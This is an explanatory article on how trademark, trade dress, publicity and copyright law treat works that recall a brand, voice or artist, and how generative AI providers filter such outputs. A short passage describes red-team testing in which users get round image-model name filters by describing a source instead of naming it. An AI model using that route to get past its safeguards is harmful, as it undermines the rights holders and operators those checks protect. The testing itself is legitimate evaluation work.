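# Evocation without copying: how law and AI output rules treat works that recall a source

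## What does it mean to recall a source without copying it?

A picture, a voice or a design can make people think of a particular brand, performer or artist even when it copies nothing that belongs to them. Courts use several tests to decide when this is unlawful. The tests developed in different areas of law, covering advertisements, packaging, celebrity imitators and works of art, and they do not all depend on the same facts. Generative AI systems can now easily produce images, sound and text that recall a source, sometimes without anyone intending it. The companies that run these systems have begun to write their own rules.

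In an invented example, a small company asks an AI system for a thirty-second film to launch a cola. The film shows a glass bottle with a narrow waist and vertical ribs. The bottle has no logo, and its proportions match no bottle on sale. Many listeners mistake the singer of the jingle for a famous star who had no part in it. A street scene in the style of a living illustrator hangs on the wall behind the bottle, but the illustrator never drew that street or anything close to it.

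### Reproduction, evocation and genre

A source here is a brand, product, person, work or body of work that an audience thinks of, so the drinks brand, the star and the illustrator are all sources. The film evokes them, meaning that it brings them to mind without reproducing their protected content. Reproducing that content would mean repeating it exactly or nearly so, for instance by printing the real logo on the bottle, splicing in one of the star's recordings or redrawing a published picture.

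The film could also have shared only a genre with its sources, without evoking them. Many drinks come in glass bottles, many singers have smoky voices, and many illustrators use flat colours and thick outlines. A viewer who notices only these features recognises a kind of product, singing or illustration, but doesn't think of a particular brand, singer or illustrator.

Whether recalling a source amounts to reproducing it depends on which parts of the source are protected, and protection can cover a shape. According to Coca-Cola's own *History of Coca‑Cola*, the US Patent Office recognised the bottle's contour as a trademark in April 1961, helped by a 1949 study in which more than 99% of Americans could identify the bottle from its shape alone. An advertiser who closely copied that shape would therefore be reproducing protected content, even with a blank label.

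In one European case, a single feature separated a recognisable source from its genre. Coca-Cola holds an EU registration for its contour bottle with vertical grooves, or fluting, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Share a Coke*. In 2011 it applied to register the same contour without the grooves. Mondaq's *EU General Court reaffirms refusal of trade mark registration* reports its claim that the public would associate the plain bottle with the fluted one. The EU's General Court rejected the claim in *Coca-Cola v OHIM* (2016). It found that the plain shape had no distinctive character and was a "mere variant", in the words of BakeryandSnacks' *EU throws out Coca-Cola request to protect bottle design trademark* (2016). The case was about registration, so it does not settle whether a rival's bottle would infringe. It does show that an owner may sincerely believe a shape evokes its product when a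 court finds nothing distinctive in that shape.

Voices are harder, because listeners can disagree about which of the three things they are hearing. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), a lawsuit in California, the former NPR radio host David Greene alleges that Google copied or imitated his voice for the male host in NotebookLM. The tool turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation. Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to The Washington Post's *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it*. Greene's complaint quotes two reviewers. One heard an evocation of Greene, a voice "eerily like" his, and the other heard a genre, "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", referring to the public radio network.

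Greene also hired a voice-recognition company, which put the match at 53 to 60% on a scale from -100% to 100% and treats anything above 50% as "relatively high". Its chief executive concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene. The score is fairly weak evidence for that, because it measures how alike two voices sound, and an actor who naturally sounded like Greene could score just as high. More usefully, the company found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR presenters, which counts against the idea that people were only hearing a public-radio manner. The evidence that the AI host evokes Greene is thus much stronger than the evidence that Google copied his voice.

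### Who may sue, and over what

Four bodies of law bear on the cola film. The summaries here follow US law.

Trademark law protects the names, logos and other signs that buyers use to identify who made a product. A trademark's owner may sue a trader whose sign is likely to confuse buyers. Under *15 U.S.C. § 1125*, the owner of a famous mark may also sue over dilution, meaning harm to the mark's distinctiveness or reputation, without having to show confusion.

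Trade dress is the part of trademark law that covers the overall look of a product, its packaging or a business once that look identifies who made it. The business it identifies may sue. The book chapter *The Coca-Cola Bottle* describes the bottle as arguably the world's most famous example of trade dress.

The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their identity, and it comes mostly from state law. California's *Civil Code section 3344* covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and lets that person sue. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law*, "voice" there means the person's actual voice, though the state's judge-made law may apply to imitators.

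Copyright protects the particular form an author gives a work, which lawyers call its expression, and leaves the underlying ideas free for anyone to use. The copyright owner may sue over a work that takes too much of that expression. Courts call the test for this substantial similarity. The owner is often a publisher or a studio, so an illustrator whose style appears in an advertisement may not hold the rights to the pictures that made it recognisable.

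### Four questions for any test of evocation

However differently courts phrase these tests, each one has to answer four questions.

1. Who must recognise the source?
2. From which features?
3. How strongly?
4. What must the claimant show besides recognition?

Whose recognition the law requires can decide a case before anyone looks at the advertisement. Federal dilution law requires a mark that the "general consuming public of the United States" widely recognises, so a soda known to everyone in one state but nobody elsewhere would fail, however plainly the film pointed to it. California's rule for photographs doesn't require fame. It depends on whether someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably tell who the person is.

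The features matter because viewers can recognize a brand from something that nobody owns. The brand's owner has a weak complaint if viewers think of it only because the film shows a brown fizzy drink in glass, and a stronger one if they think of it because of the ribs. Context also affects recognition, so a waisted bottle in a perfume advertisement might remind no one of cola.

How strongly a work recalls a source can mean how many members of the audience recognise the source or how sure each of them is, and people tend to conflate the two. The 1949 bottle study measured how many people recognised the source. The voice company's score measured neither, because it compared recordings without using listeners. A single figure for "similarity" would not distinguish a film that vaguely reminds most viewers of a star from one that completely convinces one viewer in twenty.

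Depending on the doctrine, a claimant may have to show not only recognition but also that buyers were confused, that the source was harmed or is likely to be, that the source is famous, or that the use was commercial. Most of these are facts about the world outside the film, which makes the test awkward for a computer program to apply.

### How a request becomes an output

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how generative models work. A generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. During training, developers repeatedly run examples through the network, measure how far its results fall short of what they wanted, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the gap. In diffusion, a common method for images, developers add random noise to captioned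 pictures and train the network to predict the noise so that software can subtract it. When a user later types a request, or prompt, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the prompt to guide each step, until a picture is left.

The network need not look up a stored picture of a bottle to do this. Its weights hold what it has learned about cola bottles as statistical patterns, which the legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, cited by the Copyright Office, say may be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between". This range roughly matches the distinctions above. A very abstract pattern yields a generic bottle, and a very specific one yields a near copy of a training picture, which researchers call memorization. Most evocation comes from the patterns in between. Another legal scholar, Matthew Sag, calls a related difficulty the Snoopy problem: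 the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to "copy" it. A cartoon dog like Snoopy appears in many pictures, so a model can learn the dog without memorizing any one of them.

This is why the cola company could have ended up with its film by accident. *AMCR* (2025), a paper on copyright risk in generative models, notes that a request for a plumber with a red hat and blue suspenders, for example, may produce Nintendo's Mario even though the user never mentioned him.

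Keeping a source's own pictures out of the training data may do little to stop a model from recreating its characters. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) asked CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, for SpongeBob SquarePants and got a recognisable SpongeBob. They present this as a case of a model producing a character absent from its training data. But the training data could still have included SpongeBob in someone's openly licensed snapshot of a toy or costume, since the licence covers the photographer's rights.

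### Three places for a rule

A developer who wants to prevent such results can act on the request, on the output or in training.

The simplest rule on requests is a name filter, which might refuse any prompt that contains an artist's name. Users can get around it by describing the source instead of naming it. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos. The three strictest models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts that named the source. Across all fourteen models, 7 to 8% of the prompts that only described the source were refused, and 27 to 28% produced an image in which the researchers' software recognised a source. A language model wrote each description to match a particular source,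 so the figures show what a determined user can get but are weak evidence of how often an innocent request produces a recognisable source.

A rule on outputs relies on an output classifier, a program that decides whether to flag what the model produced. Some classifiers compare the output with a reference set, a list of protected sources. Hoag and colleagues instead used a model judge. They gave written criteria to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. One criterion told it to answer "no" when an image was too generic to tie to a single name. This is a small, sensible genre rule, but it leaves the judge to decide what counts as too generic.

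The third option is a training criterion, a rule or score that developers use during training so that the model itself produces or avoids certain outputs. OpenAI's image generator has protections at all three points, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company's public report on its safety tests, shows them working together. Testers wrote prompts meant to draw out forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the images broke the rules in the standard mode, compared with 6.7% in a mode that reasons first and that OpenAI trained to turn bad requests into harmless pictures. The later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks its results down by category but has no row for brands or artists' styles, so it doesn't show how well the same protections handle evocation.

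### False positives and false negatives

Such a check produces a false positive when it flags an output that the rule permits, such as an ordinary glass bottle that the classifier mistakes for a famous one. It produces a false negative when it misses an output that the rule forbids, such as the jingle under a rule against sound-alike singers. Whether a result is an error therefore depends on the rule. If the rule forbids evocation, a classifier is right to flag the cola film. If it forbids only unlawful dilution, whether the flag is right depends on how famous the brand is and how the film affects its reputation or distinctiveness, and neither fact appears in the film.

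In OpenAI's test of the standard mode, the check on prompts would have caught 529 of 685 rule-breaking images, and the check on finished images would have caught 598. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27. OpenAI did not report how many harmless images the checks would have blocked in the same test.

Hoag and colleagues' results allow an estimate of false positives. They tested fourteen vision-language models as judges on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled, 6,885 with the intended source and 7,924 without it. The best judge was right 67.7% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of real cases it found, was 71.3%. These figures imply roughly 940 misses and 3,800 false alarms, which means the judge flagged nearly half of the pictures without the intended source. Some of the false alarms may come from the labels, because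 people marked whether a picture held the intended source while the judge was checking for any source. Even so, the false alarms probably inflate the 27 to 28% figure for prompts without names.

At high volume, even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags. OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, according to The Next Web. Suppose, using invented rates, that one image in a thousand breaks a rule against evocation, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 2.7 million images a week and wrongly flag about 30 million, so about eleven in twelve flags would be mistakes.

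## When is reminding people of a famous brand unlawful?

Dilution law matters when viewers of the cola film know that Coca-Cola did not make the drink but still think of the brand. The theory dates from the 1920s. Frank Schechter, the lawyer who did most to develop it, warned Congress in 1932 that if others could sell Rolls-Royce restaurants, trousers and candy, the carmaker would have no trademark left in ten years. Congress did not create a federal dilution claim until 1996.

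### The US test

Under the current *15 U.S.C. § 1125*, the claimant must own a famous and distinctive mark, and the defendant must have started using its own mark or trade name in commerce after the claimant's became famous. That use must be likely to dilute the claimant's mark by blurring or tarnishment. The claimant need not show competition or lost sales. The usual remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop the use.

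Many claims fail because the mark isn't famous enough. Judges look at how long and how widely the owner has advertised the mark, how much is sold under it, how many people recognise it, and whether it is registered. In *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated that a mark must be a "household name", and gave Kodak, Polaroid and Tiffany as examples. A mark that only enthusiasts know has what judges call niche fame, which isn't enough.

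Blurring is association, arising from the similarity of the two marks, that impairs the distinctiveness of the famous one. Tiffany would suffer it if so many cafés and garages took the name that people stopped thinking of the jeweller first. Congress listed six factors for judges to weigh, along with anything else relevant:

1. how similar the two marks are;
2. how distinctive the famous mark is, by its nature or through use;
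3. how far its owner has kept it to itself;
4. how widely people recognise it;
5. whether the defendant intended to create an association with it;
6. whether people actually make that association.

Only the last factor directly concerns whether the new mark reminds anyone of the old one. Similarity suggests that it will, and so does intent, because a trader who tries to evoke a brand often succeeds. Distinctiveness, exclusive use and wide recognition concern only the famous mark. Exclusive use matters because a name that several firms already share, such as Delta, used by both an airline and a maker of taps, has less distinctiveness to lose. None of the six factors measures impairment, the harm in the definition, so judges have to infer it from the rest.

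Beebe (2006), writing just before the current wording became law, stressed that Congress was targeting only blurring and tarnishment. An owner cannot win merely by showing that its mark is no longer unique.

Tarnishment is an association, arising from similarity to a famous mark, that harms the mark's reputation. It typically links the mark to shoddy goods or to something unsavoury, such as pornography. Congress gave judges no list of factors for identifying it.

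Some uses escape liability even if they dilute a famous mark. Congress excluded news reporting and commentary, noncommercial use, and fair use. Fair use includes comparative advertising and "identifying and parodying, criticizing, or commenting upon" the owner or its goods, according to the statute as quoted by IPO (2013), an association of intellectual property owners. The fair use exclusion protects only people who use the mark "other than as a designation of source" for their own goods. A comedian may mock Coca-Cola in a sketch, but a company that uses the joke as a product's brand name loses this exclusion and must defend itself under the ordinary test.

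### Actual and likely dilution

Under the original U.S. Act, the owner of a famous mark could sue over a use that "causes dilution of the distinctive quality of the mark". Courts disagreed about whether the owner had to prove that dilution had already happened.

In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a famous mark had to prove actual dilution and that, at least where the two marks are not identical, mental association does not establish it. Victor and Cathy Moseley ran a shop in Kentucky that sold lingerie and adult novelties. They called it Victor's Secret and then, after the Victoria's Secret chain complained, Victor's Little Secret. An army colonel saw an advertisement for the shop, took offence and wrote to the chain. The advertisement had plainly made him think of Victoria's Secret, but he thought badly of the shop, and nothing suggested that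 his opinion of the chain had changed.

Under that rule an owner could win only after the damage was done. In 2006 Congress rewrote the Act so that a likelihood of dilution is enough. It also named tarnishment expressly, because the Court had doubted that the old text covered it. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the new wording to the Moseleys' shop. It presumed that a seller of sex-related goods whose name clearly recalls a famous mark is likely to tarnish that mark, unless the seller produces evidence to the contrary. The Moseleys had produced none, so they lost.

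The amendment kept harm in the test and changed only how certain that harm has to be. Courts still differ over how much evidence it takes to show that harm is likely, and cases involving jokes have been the hardest.

### Two dog toys

A parody has to evoke its target for people to get the joke. In *Bad Spaniels Bites Back*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling, Harvey and Gianelli conclude that a parody necessarily satisfies the association part of the test, so the dispute is then about harm.

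In *Louis Vuitton v. Haute Diggity Dog* (2007), the Fourth Circuit considered plush chew toys that looked like small handbags, carried a CV monogram in place of LV and were called "Chewy Vuiton". The maker used that name as its brand, so it could not rely on the exclusion for parody, but the judges still considered the parody when they weighed the blurring factors. A buyer who understands a successful parody recognises the famous mark and sees at the same moment that the parody is not that mark. The judges thought that this left the real mark as distinctive as before, and perhaps made it more of an icon. Louis Vuitton therefore needed stronger evidence of blurring than it would against an ordinary imitator, and it had none. It also claimed tarnishment because a dog might choke on one of the toys, but it couldn't show that any dog had. The judges warned that a parody using Louis Vuitton's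 actual marks, rather than a play on them, could dilute those marks.

Jack Daniel's, the whiskey maker, spent more than ten years in court with VIP Products over "Bad Spaniels", a squeaky toy shaped like the whiskey's square bottle, with white lettering on a black label. VIP had changed "Old No. 7" to "Old No. 2" and "Tennessee whiskey" to "Tennessee carpet". A trial judge found infringement and tarnishment in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit reversed on tarnishment in 2020 because the toy's message was humorous. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2023, but on dilution it decided only that the noncommercial exclusion does not protect a parody that the seller uses as a brand for its own goods, as VIP did. The trial judge then found that buyers were unlikely to be confused, but again found tarnishment and issued a permanent injunction. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction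 and ordered judgment for VIP.

The appeal judges compared the marks pair by pair. Jack Daniel's had proved that its name and its registered trade dress were famous, partly with internal figures showing that about 98% of consumers knew the brand when prompted. It had not separately proved that "Old No. 7" was famous, so the judges excluded VIP's "Old No. 2" from the comparison. They also excluded "43% POO BY VOL.", because the alcohol content on a whiskey label isn't a trademark. That left the name "Bad Spaniels" and the look of the toy, and Jack Daniel's conceded that neither was tarnishing on its face. In *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs?* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, who represented a group of colleagues in the case, reads the famous trade dress as apparently just the bottle's shape and general colours, without the printed parts.

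This seems an odd way to describe what a shopper sees, since the shopper reads the whole label and most of it is lavatory jokes. But the judges also based their decision on a lack of proof that the toy, even with every joke counted, was likely to hurt the whiskey's reputation. The company's expert, Itamar Simonson, had argued that the toy reminds people of Jack Daniel's and that, according to consumer psychology, linking any food or drink with excrement produces disgust. Experiments can test whether an association lowers people's opinion of a brand, but Simonson had run no study of this toy and had not considered whether it matters that buyers can see the joke. The judges found no evidence that such a joke disgusts people on a dog toy as it would on something they eat or drink.

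Jack Daniel's relied on an expert, so the judges examined what the expert had shown. The decision doesn't require every trademark owner to commission a survey, and an owner may still rely on the marks alone if the new mark is offensive in itself. The judges did not rule on VIP's argument that the tarnishment rule is unconstitutional.

### The European link and free-riding

EU law gives similar protection to marks "with a reputation", a lower threshold than fame under American law. In *General Motors v Yplon* (1999) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, required only that a significant part of the public concerned with the product know the mark. A brand famous only among cyclists could qualify.

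In *Intel v CPM* (2008), the chip maker Intel objected to "Intelmark", a name for marketing services. The Court held that the later mark must create a "link" with the earlier one, which it does if it calls the earlier mark to the average consumer's mind. National judges decide this from all the circumstances, including how similar the marks are, how close the products are and how strong the earlier mark's reputation is.

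Besides a link, the owner must show blurring (detriment to the mark's distinctive character), tarnishment (detriment to its repute), or that the other trader has taken unfair advantage of the mark. For blurring, the Court required evidence that the owner's customers had changed their economic behaviour, or a serious likelihood that they would. In a later case it let judges deduce such a change from the probabilities and normal practice in the trade, but not from "mere suppositions".

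Unfair advantage, or free-riding, has no counterpart in US dilution law. In *L'Oréal v Bellure* (2009), Bellure made cheap perfumes that smelled like L'Oréal's, in bottles and boxes that recalled the originals, although nobody confused the two. The Court held that a trader who rides on the coat-tails of a mark with a reputation may be acting unfairly even if the mark and its owner suffer no harm. It added that the more immediately and strongly the sign brings the mark to mind, the more likely it is that the trader is taking unfair advantage. Strong recognition is thus evidence of the wrong, which is the closest trademark law comes to forbidding evocation itself. (The EU's separate rules on protected food names such as Champagne do forbid "evocation", as Maastricht University's *GI protection against evocation* explains.) English judges still follow this case law but have narrowed the rule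 slightly by requiring a change in economic behaviour, or a risk of one, for unfair advantage too.

### Claims over AI outputs

Four rulings from 2025 and 2026 deal with dilution or reputation claims against AI companies. In all four, the trademark owner complains that a model printed its mark or a garbled version of it, so these cases are closer to reproduction than to the cola film. Three are American and came at an early stage, when the judge assumes the claimant's version of the facts is true and decides whether it would amount to a claim.

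Several newspapers, including the *New York Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and *The Denver Post*, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over text that the companies' models had wrongly attributed to them. They say that putting their names on "lower-quality and inaccurate writing" tarnishes the names. The Southern District of New York (2025), a federal trial court, let the claim proceed in April. OpenAI had disputed only whether the names were famous. Judge Sidney Stein was satisfied by the newspapers' account of more than a century in print, circulation in all fifty states and numerous Pulitzer Prizes, eleven of them for the *Daily News*. Microsoft challenged only the parallel claim under New York law, arguing that the state was regulating commerce outside its borders, and lost. The order does not decide whether readers who see an invented story under the name of *The Denver Post* think less of the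 paper, which is the point on which Jack Daniel's failed.

Judge Stein was stricter with Ziff Davis, which publishes technology, gaming and health sites, in the Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). That December order lets the dilution claim go ahead for the mark MASHABLE and dismisses it for six others, including CNET and IGN. Dilution law protects marks rather than publications. Ziff Davis had alleged that Mashable published and won its following under the MASHABLE mark, but for the other six it had described only well-known publications. Audience size doesn't explain the difference, since Mashable had 12.9 million visitors a month and the other six sites had between 3.2 and 23.9 million.

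Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI in both California and England. Some pictures from Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, carried a distorted copy of Getty's watermark. On 23 April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the Northern District of California let the dilution claims go forward in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd*. Her reasoning on dilution, like Judge Stein's, is about fame. Getty cited 2.8 billion searches a year on its website and more than 708,000 customers, but gave no figures on how many ordinary consumers recognise its name. Its evidence of fame was enough at this stage but may not be at trial. Judge Thompson cited an earlier case in which Pinterest, with 25 million monthly users, failed to prove at trial that it was a household name.

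Only the English case, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), has reached a full trial. In the High Court, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith applied the test from *Intel* and *L'Oréal*. Stability did not contest the link, and the judge accepted that a clear watermark on a synthetic picture would "immediately and strongly" bring Getty's mark to mind. She still dismissed the reputation claim in full (SCL, *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*).

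In its pleadings on blurring, Getty argued that customers would generate pictures like its own to avoid paying for a licence. The judge pointed out that anyone who tried this and got a watermark would have another picture they couldn't use. Getty also argued that marked pictures would proliferate, but it had no estimate of how many such pictures UK users had generated and no real-life example from after early 2023. The judge couldn't generalise from the few examples she had, because the watermarks varied from picture to picture and some were illegible, unlike the identical labels a manufacturer prints on its boxes.

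For its tarnishment claim, Getty relied on pictures of a partly undressed Miley Cyrus, the singer, that carried its watermark. Getty's own side had generated them for the case. Stability said the experiments had produced at least 1,000 images of Cyrus, 19 of which had watermarks. The judge accepted that a real user could have got such a picture, but found "not a scrap of evidence" that anyone had.

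Getty won on confusion, but only for a few specific images. The judge found that many users would take a legible watermark on them to mean that Getty had supplied the picture or had licensed its photographs for training. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the infringement finding, according to Mondaq's *getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty's own appeal, described in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, is about copyright.

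### Recognition and the rest of the test

| What the claimant must show | US dilution | EU and UK reputation | Is it about recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark is well known | A household name nationwide | Known to a significant part of the relevant public | Yes, of the mark in general |
| The new sign recalls it | Association arising from similarity | A link in the average consumer's mind | Yes, of the mark in this particular use |
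| Something follows from that | Likely harm to distinctiveness or reputation | Likely harm to either, or unfair advantage | No |
| The use is of the wrong kind | Commercial, and outside the exclusions | In the course of trade, without due cause | No |

If the bottle in the cola film makes most viewers think of Coca-Cola, Coca-Cola would have little trouble showing either kind of recognition. In the United States, it would also have to show that its own bottle was likely to become less distinctive or that its reputation was likely to suffer. The first would depend partly on how many other drinks already come in ribbed bottles with a waist. The second is hard to argue from a cheerful advertisement for a similar drink. The small company couldn't use the parody exclusion, because the bottle is its own packaging and the film isn't a joke about Coca-Cola. In the EU, Coca-Cola could argue that the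 company was using Coca-Cola's appeal to sell a new drink, and it wouldn't have to show any damage to itself. The company could therefore win in the United States and lose in the EU, even if viewers in both places made the same association.

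## When does a distinctive look belong to someone?

Coca-Cola could also sue the small company over trade dress. It would have to show that people are likely to be confused about who made or approved the new drink, but it would no longer have to show harm to its own mark.

In *Two Pesos v. Taco Cabana*, which reached the Supreme Court in 1992, Taco Cabana, a Texas chain of Mexican restaurants, accused a rival of copying its look. The trial judge asked the jury whether the chain had a definable look, whether that look was functional, whether it identified the chain, and whether the rival's version was likely to confuse ordinary customers. Anyone claiming an unregistered look must win on every point. The law presumes that a registered look, such as Coca-Cola's bottle, is valid.

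### Naming the look

The limits of a look are less obvious than those of a word or a logo, so the claimant has to describe it. Taco Cabana listed patios, murals, bright colours, neon stripes, awnings and umbrellas. In *Glassybaby, LLC v. Provide Gifts, Inc., et al*, a federal trial court in Washington State dismissed a claim over glass candle holders because the maker had not described them in enough detail. The maker tried again with measurements, which appear in the court's 2011 order: a round container about 3.75 inches tall and at most 2.5 inches wide, with convex sides, a wide opening and a thick, clear base.

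A company claiming a distinctive look must list its features, because a competitor can't tell from pictures alone which ones to avoid. Judges assess those features in combination, so a particular arrangement of awnings, murals and neon might identify one chain even though nobody owns awnings.

### Showing that the look identifies a maker

Some looks are inherently distinctive, meaning that buyers naturally take them as a sign of who made the product. Others acquire secondary meaning when buyers learn to link them with one maker. The jury found Taco Cabana's décor inherently distinctive but found no secondary meaning in Texas. The Supreme Court held that inherent distinctiveness was enough for legal protection, partly because requiring secondary meaning would let competitors copy a small new business while the business was still building a reputation.

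The Court took a stricter line on product design in *Wal-Mart v. Samara Brothers* (2000). Wal-Mart sent a supplier photographs of Samara's seersucker outfits for children, and the supplier copied sixteen of them with minor changes. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that an unregistered product design always needs secondary meaning to be protected. He reasoned that buyers tend to see packaging as a sign of the maker, but assume that even a very odd design, such as a cocktail shaker shaped like a penguin, is meant to make the product more useful or appealing. He also worried that a vaguer test would let established firms deter newcomers with plausible lawsuits.

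Justice Scalia's example of a hard case was the classic Coca-Cola bottle. It is packaging to someone who drinks the cola and throws the bottle away, and a product to someone who collects bottles. In doubtful cases, he told judges to treat the look as product design and require secondary meaning.

Claimants can prove secondary meaning with surveys, buyers' testimony, sales and advertising figures, long and exclusive use, or evidence that the defendant copied on purpose. Deliberate copying is ambiguous evidence, however, because Wal-Mart's supplier, for example, may have copied Samara's appliquéd hearts and flowers because parents liked them regardless of who made them.

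### Showing that the look is not functional

Trade dress law doesn't protect functional features, meaning those that are essential to a product's use or purpose or that affect its cost or quality. Marketing Displays sold road-sign stands with two visible springs that kept them upright in strong wind. When its patents expired, a competitor copied the springs. In *TrafFix Devices v. Marketing Displays* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the trade dress claim without considering whether buyers linked the springs with the company or whether the competitor could have used three springs or hidden them. Congress requires anyone claiming an unregistered look to prove that it is not functional.

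Decorative features need a separate test, because a pattern can serve no practical purpose and still be the reason people buy a product. Judges ask whether reserving the feature for one firm would put its competitors at a significant disadvantage unrelated to reputation. Lawyers call this aesthetic functionality. For example, reserving ribbed bottles for one company would hurt other bottlers if drinkers find the ribs elegant. But if drinkers like the ribs only because the ribs remind them of Coca-Cola, the disadvantage comes from reputation, and the ribs can stay protected.

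### Showing that confusion is likely

Confusion includes the belief that the claimant sponsored or approved a product, as well as the belief that it made it. Judges estimate the likelihood from a list of factors that varies a little between courts. The Ninth Circuit, whose law governs the artists' case described below, uses eight, from *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979):

1. how strong the claimant's mark or look is;
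2. how closely the two sides' goods are related;
3. how similar the two marks or looks are;
4. whether anyone has actually been confused;
5. whether the two sides sell through the same channels;
6. how carefully buyers choose such goods;
7. what the defendant intended in choosing the mark;
8. how likely either side is to expand into the other's market.

Strength, similarity and intent matter for both confusion and blurring. Sales channels and buyers' care matter for confusion because they affect whether someone will make a mistake. A clear label can therefore defeat a trade dress claim even when the shape underneath strongly recalls another brand. The bottle in the cola film has no logo, which helps Coca-Cola.

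Confused buyers rarely come forward, so lawyers commission surveys. In a common format, named after a 1976 case about Eveready batteries, interviewers show likely buyers the defendant's product without mentioning the claimant. They ask who makes it, whether the maker is connected with another company or has its permission, and why the buyer thinks so.

Some people name the market leader when they see any brown fizzy drink, so counting everyone who answers "Coca-Cola" would overstate the confusion. The researcher therefore assigns people at random to two groups. The test group sees the film with the waisted, ribbed bottle, and the control group sees the same film with a bottle that lacks the claimed shape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 62 of 200 people in the test group (31%) and 34 of 200 in the control group (17%) name Coca-Cola. Net confusion is the difference, 14 percentage points.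 With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 22 points. Judges have no fixed pass mark, but they often accept net figures above about 15% as support for a claim and treat figures below 10% as evidence against it.

The survey's result depends heavily on the control bottle, because researchers subtract the confusion it causes from the confusion caused by the disputed bottle. If the control keeps the ribs, they subtract some of the confusion they should be measuring. If it removes the ribs but also changes the colour of the drink, they attribute confusion caused by the colour to the bottle.

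A survey of secondary meaning works much the same way, except that people see the claimant's own look with the names removed and say whether they associate it with one company, several or none. An answer of "one company" counts even if they can't name the company, because the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, protects signs that indicate a source "even if that source is unknown".

### Artists' styles before generative AI

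A painter's style can identify one person at least as strongly as a bottle identifies one company, and a few artists have tried to protect theirs as trade dress. The best-known success is Spatt (1992), *Romm Art Creations Ltd. v. Simcha Intern., Inc*, in which New York trial judge Arthur Spatt ordered the defendants to stop selling another artist's posters that resembled Itzchak Tarkay's posters of women in cafés. In *Recent acquisitions* (2018), Tushnet calls the decision "absolutely terrible". Spatt found the style inherently distinctive because it was artistic and imaginative, which is true of a great many paintings. After *Wal-Mart*, artists probably can't rely on inherent distinctiveness in this way, because buyers of a poster are paying for the picture itself, which makes it much more like product design than packaging.

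In 2005, the glass artist Dale Chihuly sued over a former employee's sculptures, which he said copied his own work inspired by sea life (Hilfer, 2006, *Lawsuit Could Clarify What Is Original in the Art World*). The judge refused to dismiss the trade dress claim, but the parties later settled, so the claim was never tested at trial.

### The claim against Midjourney

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is mainly a copyright suit, but five of the ten artists who brought it also make two trademark claims against Midjourney, which sells an image generator. In February 2022 Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, posted a "Midjourney Style List" of more than 4,700 artists' names on Discord, the chat platform where the product runs, and promoted it as a guide to styles the system could emulate. The list included all five artists: Sarah Andersen, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye, Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski.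 They also say that Midjourney's online showcase displayed images that users had made with artists' names in their prompts.

Their first claim is false endorsement, meaning that the list and showcase would lead buyers to think the artists had approved the product. Midjourney answered that nothing on the list was false, since the system does recognise the names. The artists' lawyers, Joseph Saveri, Matthew Butterick and colleagues, replied in a March 2024 brief, *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, that the suggestion of consent was false. They added that Midjourney's defence seemed to concede the other claim, since an accurate list of the styles the system can imitate is an admission that it imitates them.

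The other claim is vicarious trade dress infringement. Users make the images, but the artists say Midjourney is responsible because it controls the system and encourages people to type artists' names. Their theory concerns CLIP, a component trained on captioned pictures, which steers the generator towards images matching the prompt. Artists' names influence it especially strongly, so the lawyers call it a "trade dress database" from which a user can retrieve an artist's look by typing a name.

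The lawyers argue that Karla Ortiz's trade dress is identifiable because the system can produce a recognisable Ortiz when a user types her name. But secondary meaning requires the association to run the other way, so that buyers who see an unsigned picture think of one artist. CLIP learned from captions that already supplied the name, so its success doesn't show what a buyer would think without it.

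### What the judges have decided

Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss either claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024). The ruling came early in the case and took the artists' allegations as true. Each artist had described a look in a sentence or two. Andersen described hers as simple, cartoony and often strictly black and white, and mentioned her comic about a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. Kaye described three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen. Brom described gritty, dark fantasy, Rutkowski described lavish fantasy scenes in a classical painting style, and Ortiz described a mixture of classical realism and impressionism with macabre and surreal themes.

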